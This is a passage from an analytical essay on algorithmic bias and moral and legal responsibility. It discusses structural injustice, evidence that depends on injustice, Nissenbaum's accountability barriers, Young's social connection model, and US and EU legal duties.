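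Halving the penalty, so that c = 1, gives the three borrowers expected gains of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. The gap between the first two still grows, but more slowly, and the third can borrow without an expected loss. A lender or legislator could make this change, but nobody could find it by adjusting the model's predictions. The result depends on a simple rule for how loans affect people, so it shows a possible outcome that may not occur in a particular market.

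Facebook's auction is a good example of structural injustice, since ordinary bids by many advertisers can keep a job advertisement from women. The British police threshold is harder to explain this way. Social structure explains much of the background, such as why Black people were over-represented among the custody photographs. But that structure was much the same before and after the police chiefs reversed their order in 2024. The threshold setting changed, and the few people who chose it knew about the bias.

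Lin and Chen could answer that individuals matter in their account too, because structures exist only through what people do, and the forces that complained about losing leads were part of such a structure. That is true, but if the account also covers deliberate choices by informed officials, it no longer separates structural injustice from ordinary wrongdoing, as Sandy's story was meant to do. It seems better to use their account for the unequal risk that the chiefs inherited, and the other explanation for the chiefs' decision to let that risk rise again.

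### Judging an algorithm by its effect on society

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, want to change how we judge algorithms as well as how we explain their bias. Most measures of fairness are based on parity, meaning that some quantity, such as an error rate, is equal across groups. Kassam and Marino argue that if racism is a structure that keeps one group below another, we should ask whether using an algorithm strengthens or weakens that structure. They limit their proposal to racial discrimination in the United States.

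Some car insurers track where and when people drive. A worker with a badly paid job and an erratic schedule may have to drive through dangerous areas, and poor people file claims for small losses that others would pay for themselves. The industry considers higher premiums for these drivers fair because they match the expected cost. But Black Americans are poorer on average, so this pricing also charges them more as a group, even though they have less money.

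This approach applies to the health-care score, which passed a parity test on cost but gave sicker Black patients less help. A social-impact test would have started with who received the care.

Chat models that favour Black applicants are a poor fit for the standard. Their preference might slightly reduce racial inequality, which the standard seems to count in their favour. But a white applicant whom an employer rejects because of race has a complaint that does not depend on the position of white people in general, and parity, despite its faults, accounts for that complaint.

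The evidence Kassam and Marino ask for, about a system's effect on society, is more important than error rates but also harder to get. An auditor can calculate error rates from a company's records, but the effect on society depends on what happens to people for years afterwards, and usually nobody has collected that information. The study of Facebook's job advertisements, for example, did not even include data on who applied.

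### Would every accurate prediction be biased?

If bias lies in society, an accurate predictor in an unequal society seems bound to be biased, and "bias" no longer refers to something we could avoid. Johnson can accept this, because calling a predictor biased is not a criticism under a neutral definition of bias. Lin and Chen can reply that a system is biased only if it makes inequality worse. A judge or a police officer still can't learn from either reply which accurate evidence to be wary of.

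In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two imagined systems for sending out police. One forecasts crime from past records. The other responds to reports of violent crime by searching footage from cameras spread evenly across the city. If crime is concentrated in minority neighbourhoods, both systems will send more officers there, and more innocent residents will be stopped and searched. Even so, the forecasting system seems less fair than the camera system.

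Their explanation is that the two kinds of evidence depend on injustice to different degrees. The test has four steps:

1. Find the mechanism that makes the evidence informative.
2. Ask whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the injustice.
4. Ask whether the evidence would still be informative there.

Past crime predicts future crime in some neighbourhoods because segregation and disinvestment concentrated poverty in them. Without that history, crime would probably be more evenly spread, and records of past crime would be of little use in deciding where to patrol. A camera would still record whoever stood in front of it. A forecast of pickpocketing at a busy station would also still work, because crowds would attract thieves in a just society too.

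Evidence that fails the test can still be useful. Loi and colleagues say such evidence calls for more caution about punishing people and gives an extra reason to help them. For example, patients without stable housing might benefit less from a drug because they cannot store it or get to appointments. This evidence fails the test, so a hospital should not use it to refuse treatment, but could use it as a reason to offer transport and housing. If diabetes makes the drug less effective in the body, the evidence passes, even if injustice caused the diabetes, because transport would not change how the body responds to the drug.

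This answers the objection fairly well, since plenty of accurate evidence passes, but it is harder to apply to real systems. Loi and colleagues name PredPol as relying on unjust patterns, yet they would accept a forecast based on a run of recent break-ins on one block. By their reasoning, the part of PredPol's formula that uses a square's usual crime rate is suspect, while the part that responds to recent crimes is probably acceptable.

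The test also misses some unfairness. In a just society with equal access to doctors, spending would be a better guide to need than it is now. Cost therefore passes the test as evidence of need, although its actual use disadvantaged sick Black patients. Face matching also passes, because the link between a face and its photograph is physical. But the police search a gallery that reflects past arrests, which is more like a city with unevenly placed cameras. And the test does not measure whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups. It can identify one reason for caution, but it should not be used to certify that a system is fair.

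### Society is not the only source

Stinson objects that Johnson considers only biased data and overlooks bias in the algorithms themselves. In 2020, officials in the United Kingdom cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used a model to adjust teachers' grades. The model relied so heavily on each school's past results that a pupil could not get an A* if nobody at the school had ever had one. The records of past results were complete, and Stinson thinks exam results are probably less biased than teachers' grades. The unfairness came from how the model used schools' past results to judge individual pupils.

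A standard method for sorting data into clusters has a comparable fault. It places a fixed number of centres to minimise the total distance from all points to their nearest centre. Suppose two clinics are to be placed this way along a road where a hundred people live at kilometre 0, a hundred at kilometre 10, and five members of a minority at kilometre 16. The method puts the clinics at 0 and 10, which leaves a total distance of 30 kilometres, all of it travelled by the five minority members.

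A planner could instead minimise the average distance for whichever group is worse off. The second clinic would then go at kilometre 14, and both groups would travel 2 kilometres on average. The total distance would rise to 410 kilometres, so this is not obviously the better plan. Both plans use the same accurate map and serve the same people, so the planner's choice of what to minimise determines who has to travel.

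Engineers make the same kind of choice whenever they train a model for the highest average accuracy, which rewards it for suiting the majority. Social conditions may explain why nobody on a team notices this. Stinson suggests that designers who have always been near the average may not think of people who are not. The design can still add to an existing disadvantage, as Facebook's auction did with the difference in what advertisers pay to reach men and women.

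## Who can be held responsible, and what structural explanations leave unsettled

A planner who chooses where to put two clinics can explain the choice to the people who have to travel. In most of the seven cases, nobody explained the decisions until researchers, journalists or a court asked. Some philosophers respond by looking for duties that do not depend on blame. Their proposals often do not make clear who must do what, and lawmakers have assigned duties in their own ways.

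### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems with Batya Friedman and also described four barriers to accountability. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty actions caused it. They are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She feared that computers would lead to more and more harms that nobody would answer for. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the four barriers to systems that learn from data.

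One barrier to assigning responsibility is the problem of many hands. Different teams frame the task, collect the data, train the model and monitor its use. Many of them build on another company's general-purpose model, which is also the work of many people. If a résumé tool marks down applicants who write in African American English, the language model's developer can say it did not design the model for hiring, and the tool's vendor can say it did not train the model.

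Cooper and colleagues think engineers can trace such harms, for example by auditing each stage of development separately. The cases partly support this. Many people worked on the health-care score and the police face-matching system, but one vendor chose cost as the score's label and one council of police chiefs lowered the system's threshold. Those choices were easy to trace once outsiders had the data or the documents.

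Another barrier is the excuse that every large program has bugs. Machine learning makes this excuse more believable, because even a good model gets some cases wrong. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, developers expect a skin-cancer detector to be right 94 per cent of the time. They can then dismiss a missed tumour as one of the expected errors, or blame a bug if the detector does much worse than 94 per cent.

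An average can also hide unequal errors. Suppose the detector examines 900 people with light skin and 100 with dark skin, and makes 40 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. It is right 94 per cent of the time, as promised, but its error rate is about 4.4 per cent for light-skinned people and 20 per cent for dark-skinned people. Its developers are responsible for treating the overall average as a sufficient test.

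People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. They can use mathematics as a similar excuse. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe, which answered the charge of bias in COMPAS by pointing out that different measures of fairness conflict. That is true, but people still had to choose between the measures. Developers can also blame chance, but changing only the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well a tumour detector performs, so a developer who never tested this cannot simply call a missed tumour bad luck.

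Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability, where companies claim strong rights over their software but disclaim liability for what it does. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that intellectual property rights can keep civil rights law from addressing biased algorithms. Eric Loomis faced this obstacle when Northpointe kept its formula secret. Katyal's remedies include impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could help most in cases like the British one, where officials had test results that the public lacked.

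### When the user takes the blame

A system's owners can also blame the person who uses it. Cooper and colleagues say this has happened after accidents involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature. British officers who accept a false face match could be blamed in the same way.

According to Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, human reviewers can take responsibility for a system's decisions only if they understand how it reached its proposal, can weigh the moral and legal issues, and have enough time to check it properly. A recruiter with 300 ranked applications to read by Friday may meet none of these conditions. An employer that relies on that recruiter to catch the software's bias should share the blame if the recruiter misses it.

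Developers are often willing to accept more responsibility than the problem of many hands suggests. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) draws on studies that asked AI developers about their moral role. The developers saw themselves as responsible for more than their assigned tasks. But they lacked a strong professional community to scrutinize their choices, and their workplaces often made it hard to act on their own judgment.

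### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think learning systems raise a deeper problem, which Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap in 2004. Lin and Chen point out that engineers often cannot fully explain how a model reaches its outputs, so it is hard to show that they knew what it would do. They may also have too little control over the result, because many technologies, as well as many people, contribute to it.

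In these cases the gap in responsibility looks fairly small. Amazon's engineers could hardly have predicted that their models would reward the word "executed", but they could foresee that models trained on mostly male résumés might favour men, and they could compare the ratings of men and women. Once a test has shown a bias, a company cannot excuse continued use of the model by saying that nobody understands how the bias works. A gap remains for the first people a system harms in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

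Even when everyone knows who made a decision, that person may never have to answer for it. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is somebody entitled to demand an explanation, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. Accountability therefore requires settling who answers to whom, for what and in what circumstances. In the face-matching case the actors were easy to identify, but for more than a year the data regulator did not know there was anything to question them about.

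### A duty without blame

In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim reject two answers to the question of who should put an injustice right when no particular person is to blame. The first is that everyone is responsible together, which in practice leaves the job to the state and overlooks the private companies that shape AI. The second is that nobody is responsible, which is wrong because people can have a duty without deserving blame. For example, if you spill water on a friend's laptop through no fault of your own, you do not deserve blame, but you may still have to pay for the repair.

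Iris Marion Young based a theory of justice on this kind of duty. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) argues that duties of justice come from the social processes that connect people, not from living under the same government. The theory grew out of the campaign against sweatshops. According to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), shoppers do nothing morally wrong when they buy clothes, yet many felt responsible for the conditions of the workers who made them.

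Young contrasted this "social connection model" with the usual model of liability.

| | Liability | Social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Those who caused the harm and had enough knowledge and control | Everyone whose actions help to keep an unjust structure going |
| Main concern | A past harm | Future change |
| What follows | Blame, punishment or damages | A duty to work with others to change the structure |
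| Position of the victims | Others owe them an answer | They share the duty |

People can often escape liability by saying that they did not know, were following their employer's instructions or had no power to change anything. Buddeberg explains that none of these excuses removes the duty Young describes. For ordinary individuals, this duty mainly means working with others. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown interprets it as a responsibility to take part in global civil society.

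Young argues that victims share the duty because they have the strongest motive to change the structure and know most about its effects. But they may have little power, so they often depend on help from people who are better off.

### Young's four guides, applied to job advertisements

A duty shared by almost everyone is not much use until each person knows what to do. Young suggested considering power, privilege, interest and collective ability, and Lin and Chen recommend doing the same for AI bias. Facebook's job advertisements are a good test of this approach because many parties affect who sees them.

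| Guide | Who it picks out | A concrete task |
|---|---|---|
| Power: a large capacity to change the structure | Meta | Correct the delivery of job advertisements as strongly as it corrects housing advertisements in the United States, and let outsiders test the result |
| Privilege: benefiting from the structure as it is | Employers that get cheap views because the auction avoids expensive audiences | Ask Facebook for the widest reach instead of likely applicants, advertise elsewhere too, and accept the extra cost |
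| Interest: suffering from the structure | Women looking for this kind of work | Give researchers or campaign groups a record of the advertisements they see |
| Collective ability: belonging to a group that can act together | Members of unions and women's organisations | Combine those records and file complaints that no single applicant could support |

The tasks depend on one another. A woman looking for work cannot see which advertisements she misses, so she needs either data from Meta or an organisation that can compare her records with other people's. Meta could act without her or an organisation, and its task would probably do more good than the other three combined.

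Lin and Chen also mention Robin Zheng's proposal that people work out their share of the duty from their social roles, such as employee, parent, teacher or citizen. This is easier to apply, since most people already know their roles. Engineers, for example, can question the label a model is trained to predict. Lin and Chen describe how Pierson and colleagues did this for knee pain. Patients from disadvantaged groups report more pain than doctors' readings of their X-rays would explain, and the guidelines for those readings are based mostly on white British patients. The researchers trained a model to predict patients' own pain reports instead of the doctors' readings. It explained much more of the difference in pain between groups than the doctors' readings did.

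Citizens can help decide how a system should work. In 2019 the United Kingdom's National Institute for Health Research convened two juries of randomly chosen citizens to discuss the trade-off between accuracy and explainability in AI systems. Their preferences depended on what the system was for, which suggests that a company should not assume the same balance suits every use.

Roles can also be part of the problem. An advertising buyer whose job is to get the cheapest clicks may do it well by reaching mostly men. For Zheng's proposal to help, employers would have to change what they count as doing the job well.

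### What the duty leaves open

Young's guides do not specify who must act first. An employer that pays more to reach women may lose out to rivals that do not, and Meta may wait for a regulator to set one rule for every platform. Each could accept its share of the duty and still do nothing. Lin and Chen acknowledge that the duty sets a goal and leaves people to decide how to pursue it.

Buddeberg takes a partial answer from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that everyone shares a responsibility to discover problems, discuss them and make sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. On this view, an early task is to create an institution that can assign the other tasks. Buddeberg gives the European AI Office as an example. This helps with coordination, but somebody still has to start the discussion and persuade powerful companies to accept its outcome.

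The guides also do not specify how much action is enough. Meta could reduce the gap between the eligible audience and the actual one to 10 per cent, or to zero, and its correction already raises advertisers' costs. An employer could spend an extra $100 on a job advertisement, or an extra $10,000. Without a limit, an employer cannot tell when it has done its share, and if it is unwilling to do more, it can call any effort sufficient.

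Compensation is harder still. Suppose Facebook's auction hides a well-paid driving job from 10,000 women. If one in 100 would have applied, and employers would have hired one in 50 of those applicants, two women missed out on a job, but nobody can identify them. Cooper and colleagues describe the general difficulty of deciding whether a company should answer to everyone it exposed to a risk or only to the individuals it harmed. If the two jobs were worth $80,000 in total to the women who missed out, sharing that sum among all 10,000 would give each $8.

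Young's model cannot settle this because it is about changing the future. Young meant it to supplement liability, so this limit is not a mistake in the theory. But if nobody is liable, the two women get nothing under either model. The laptop example does not help much, because one person spilled the water, while thousands of advertisers each affected the price of reaching women.

### Can people be blamed for ignoring the duty?

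Young kept this duty separate from blame, and Lin and Chen note that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum criticised the separation. If Meta has a duty to correct its job advertising, knows how to do it and chooses not to for years, it seems odd that nobody may blame it, because a duty that people can ignore without blame is hardly a duty.

A defender of Young could reply that blame makes people defensive and that a campaign for change needs allies. This is a good reason for campaigners to be lenient with shoppers and small employers, who have little power and may not understand the problem, but a weak one for sparing a company that knows about the harm and can reduce it.

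McKeown makes a useful distinction here. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, summarise the three kinds of structural injustice it produces:

- Pure structural injustice comes from people acting acceptably, with no intention of harming or exploiting others.
- Avoidable structural injustice continues because powerful agents could change the structure but fail to do so. McKeown's example is homelessness in rich countries, which their governments could end.
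- Deliberate structural injustice continues because powerful agents keep it going for their own gain. In McKeown's example, multinational companies threaten to leave a country in order to keep garment workers' wages low.

McKeown holds powerful agents morally responsible for two kinds of injustice, the avoidable and the deliberate. Branford and Kraft apply this distinction to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Several contain too many questions about men and Western places. No single developer created the system of benchmarks, and most researchers mean well. But the leading companies now have the power to change the system, so Branford and Kraft call the injustice avoidable.

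An injustice can change category as people learn more. When advertisers first bid up the price of reaching young women, the effect on job advertisements may have been a pure structural injustice. It became avoidable once researchers had published evidence of the effect and Meta had built a system that could correct it. Evidence can therefore create responsibility, which gives companies a reason to avoid looking for it. A legal duty to test would remove that reason.

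McKeown's distinction helps identify who may deserve blame, but not how much a powerful agent must give up to avoid it. For example, the British police chiefs could have kept the higher threshold, but they would have lost leads.

### Is it always wrong to add to an injustice?

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* disputes an assumption behind much of this debate, that anyone who adds to a structural injustice acts wrongly. In its example, if society unfairly favours people who are white, heterosexual and conventionally good-looking, the singer Taylor Swift benefits, and every ticket she sells makes the resulting inequality a little worse. Perhaps the state should tax her more, but selling tickets does not seem wrong. Similarly, a family that sells its house before other people's racism lowers the price may add to segregation without doing anything wrong.

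The paper's medical example is closer to the cases in this report. Suppose clinic staff detect 90 per cent of serious diabetic eye disease among the people they screen. New software detects 97 per cent in a minority group, M, and 100 per cent in everyone else. Members of M attend screening less often, because discrimination has left many of them in insecure work and with less knowledge of preventive care. They make up 7.3 per cent of the patients the clinic refers to specialists. For every 1,000 referrals made without the software, introducing it would have roughly the following effect.

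| | Staff alone | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals from group M | 73 | 79 |
| Referrals from everyone else | 927 | 1,030 |
| Group M's share | 7.3% | 7.1% |

The software increases the inequality, but more members of M get treatment, so it is hard to see why a doctor would be wrong to use it. If it detected only 89 per cent of cases in M, however, doctors who used it for everyone would give M's patients worse care than before, and any reasonable moral view would count that against using it.

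The paper also argues that calling an algorithm biased in a law, an official guideline or a public campaign amounts to a moral demand. People may make such demands only if nobody could reasonably disagree with them. The standard for reasonable disagreement is high: both sides must reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and be adequately motivated by morality. The paper therefore allows people to make the charge of bias only if three conditions hold:

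1. The algorithm is less accurate for the group than for others.
2. Its use leads to an unjust distribution, even by the most permissive reasonable view of justice.
3. Nobody could reasonably deny that this happened because its users neglected their responsibilities.

The argument that people can add to an injustice without acting wrongly is convincing, but the three conditions exclude too much. The health-care score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so it would fail the first condition unless we measured its accuracy by health. The third condition covers only users, although the vendor made the most important mistake by choosing cost as the label. A rule that lets the most permissive reasonable view prevail is not neutral towards the people an algorithm disadvantages, because a hospital that keeps using a disputed score also imposes one view of justice on its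 patients.

Another approach starts from a duty not to compound injustice. The paper quotes a definition from health care under which AI is biased when it "compounds existing inequities". This duty is more definite than Young's because it applies to one person making one decision. But if compounding means widening any gap, the duty would forbid the eye software even though it helps both groups.

A narrower duty would forbid only decisions that leave victims of injustice worse off. It would allow the eye software and rule out the Dutch citizenship indicator, which exposed foreign parents to extra checks. Whether it would forbid the health-care score depends on which comparison matters. A sick Black patient who misses out on a nurse is worse off than she would be under a fair score, but no worse off than if the programme did not exist.

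### Tracing a remedy to past discrimination

American constitutional law raises more precise questions than Young does about who must act and how much they must do. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, which is mainly about government bodies, Ho and Xiang (2020) warn that courts may treat many methods for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action, especially those that give racial groups different cut-offs. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 extra points out of 150, which has much the same effect as giving them a lower cut-off.

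Ho and Xiang see cases about government contracts as a better legal basis for correcting algorithms. Under those cases, a government may give minority-owned businesses a numerical preference if there is strong evidence that the government helped cause their disadvantage, and if the preference fits the discrimination it is meant to remedy. Governments look for this evidence by comparing minority-owned firms' share of qualified businesses with their share of contracts.

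Suppose minority-owned firms are 15 per cent of a city's qualified businesses but win only 9 per cent of its contracts, a gap of 6 percentage points. If the city can trace 4 of those points to its own past discrimination, it has grounds to correct those 4. The other 2 may also come from injustice, such as banks refusing to lend to these firms, but the city would need further evidence to justify correcting them.

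This approach identifies who is responsible and roughly for how much. It also encourages institutions to study their own history. Ho and Xiang suggest that a university might find that its preference for alumni's children had disadvantaged minority applicants by an average of 20 points, which could justify adding 20 points to their scores. However, an institution that documents its own discrimination may give others evidence to use against it in court.

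The main weakness is that a government may be unable to trace much of an inequality to its own actions. In a 1978 case about admissions to the medical school at the University of California, Davis, the school was too new to show past discrimination of its own. Justice Lewis Powell called discrimination by society in general "an amorphous concept of injury". Ho and Xiang give the modern example of a public agency that trains a hiring model on a technology company's data. The model may reproduce the company's bias, but the agency would struggle to show that it was responsible for that bias.

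Courts could reduce this problem by taking a broader view of responsibility. In one contracting case, the Supreme Court suggested that a government could act if it had been a "passive participant" in a discriminatory market. Historians have documented how federal housing policy increased segregation, which may help governments trace present inequalities to official decisions. But the law may become stricter. Ho and Xiang had warned that the doctrine was unstable, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions.

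Some remedies don't have to meet this test. For example, training the health-care score to predict illness instead of cost would help Black patients without giving anyone points for race. Tracing matters most when the only effective correction uses race directly.

### Legal duties and the harms they leave out

Lawmakers can assign a duty without deciding who deserves blame. Mills reports that in April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told US federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order could not repeal the Civil Rights Act, and private lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday* continue. But applicants who cannot afford a lawyer, or do not know that software rejected them, depend on an agency to act for them.

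Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions when it has a discriminatory effect. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by saying that they used automated technology. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, but such tests do not guarantee protection.

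The Connecticut law will not help applicants who never learn that an employer used such a tool. Employers do not have to give fuller notice, including the tool's purpose and the kinds of data it uses, until 1 October 2027.

Colorado passed a general AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189. In one sentence of a trade report, Mills says the state requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in hiring. The 2024 law contained such a duty, but that sentence is weak evidence that SB 26-189 kept it. A duty of reasonable care would help with the problem of many hands because it would apply to both the vendor and the employer, though it would not cover harm that occurs despite both being careful.

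The European Union's AI Act relies more on checks made before harm occurs. Branford and Kraft note that high-risk systems must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity before companies may sell them. This can prevent some harm, but the Act does not give injured people a right to damages, so they must seek them under other laws.

| Measure | What it does | Harm that may have no liable party |
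|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14281 | Makes disparate impact a lower priority for federal agencies | Unintentional discrimination that nobody discovers or can afford to challenge |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Prohibits AI with discriminatory effects in employment | Discriminatory effects outside employment |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Removes automation as a defence for employers | Discrimination that applicants do not know about or cannot prove |
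| Colorado's standard of reasonable care, if it still applies | Requires care from developers and deployers | Harm that occurs despite reasonable care |
| EU AI Act | Sets requirements for high-risk systems | Harm from a system that meets the requirements, if no other law covers it |

Cooper and colleagues propose strict liability for harms to which many people contribute. The party best placed to prevent a harm would have to pay for it, even if nobody could show that it was at fault. Victims would no longer bear losses that companies attribute to bad luck. In the health-care case, for example, a patient would not have to prove that the vendor should have known about the gap. However, a company could still pay compensation without publicly explaining or answering for what it did.

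Strict liability would still not help the two women who missed out on driving jobs because they never saw the advertisements, since they could not prove their loss. A legislature could instead charge Meta a fee whenever the audience for a job advertisement differed too much from the eligible audience. This would give Meta a reason to correct the skew without requiring anyone to identify the victims, but the two women would receive nothing.
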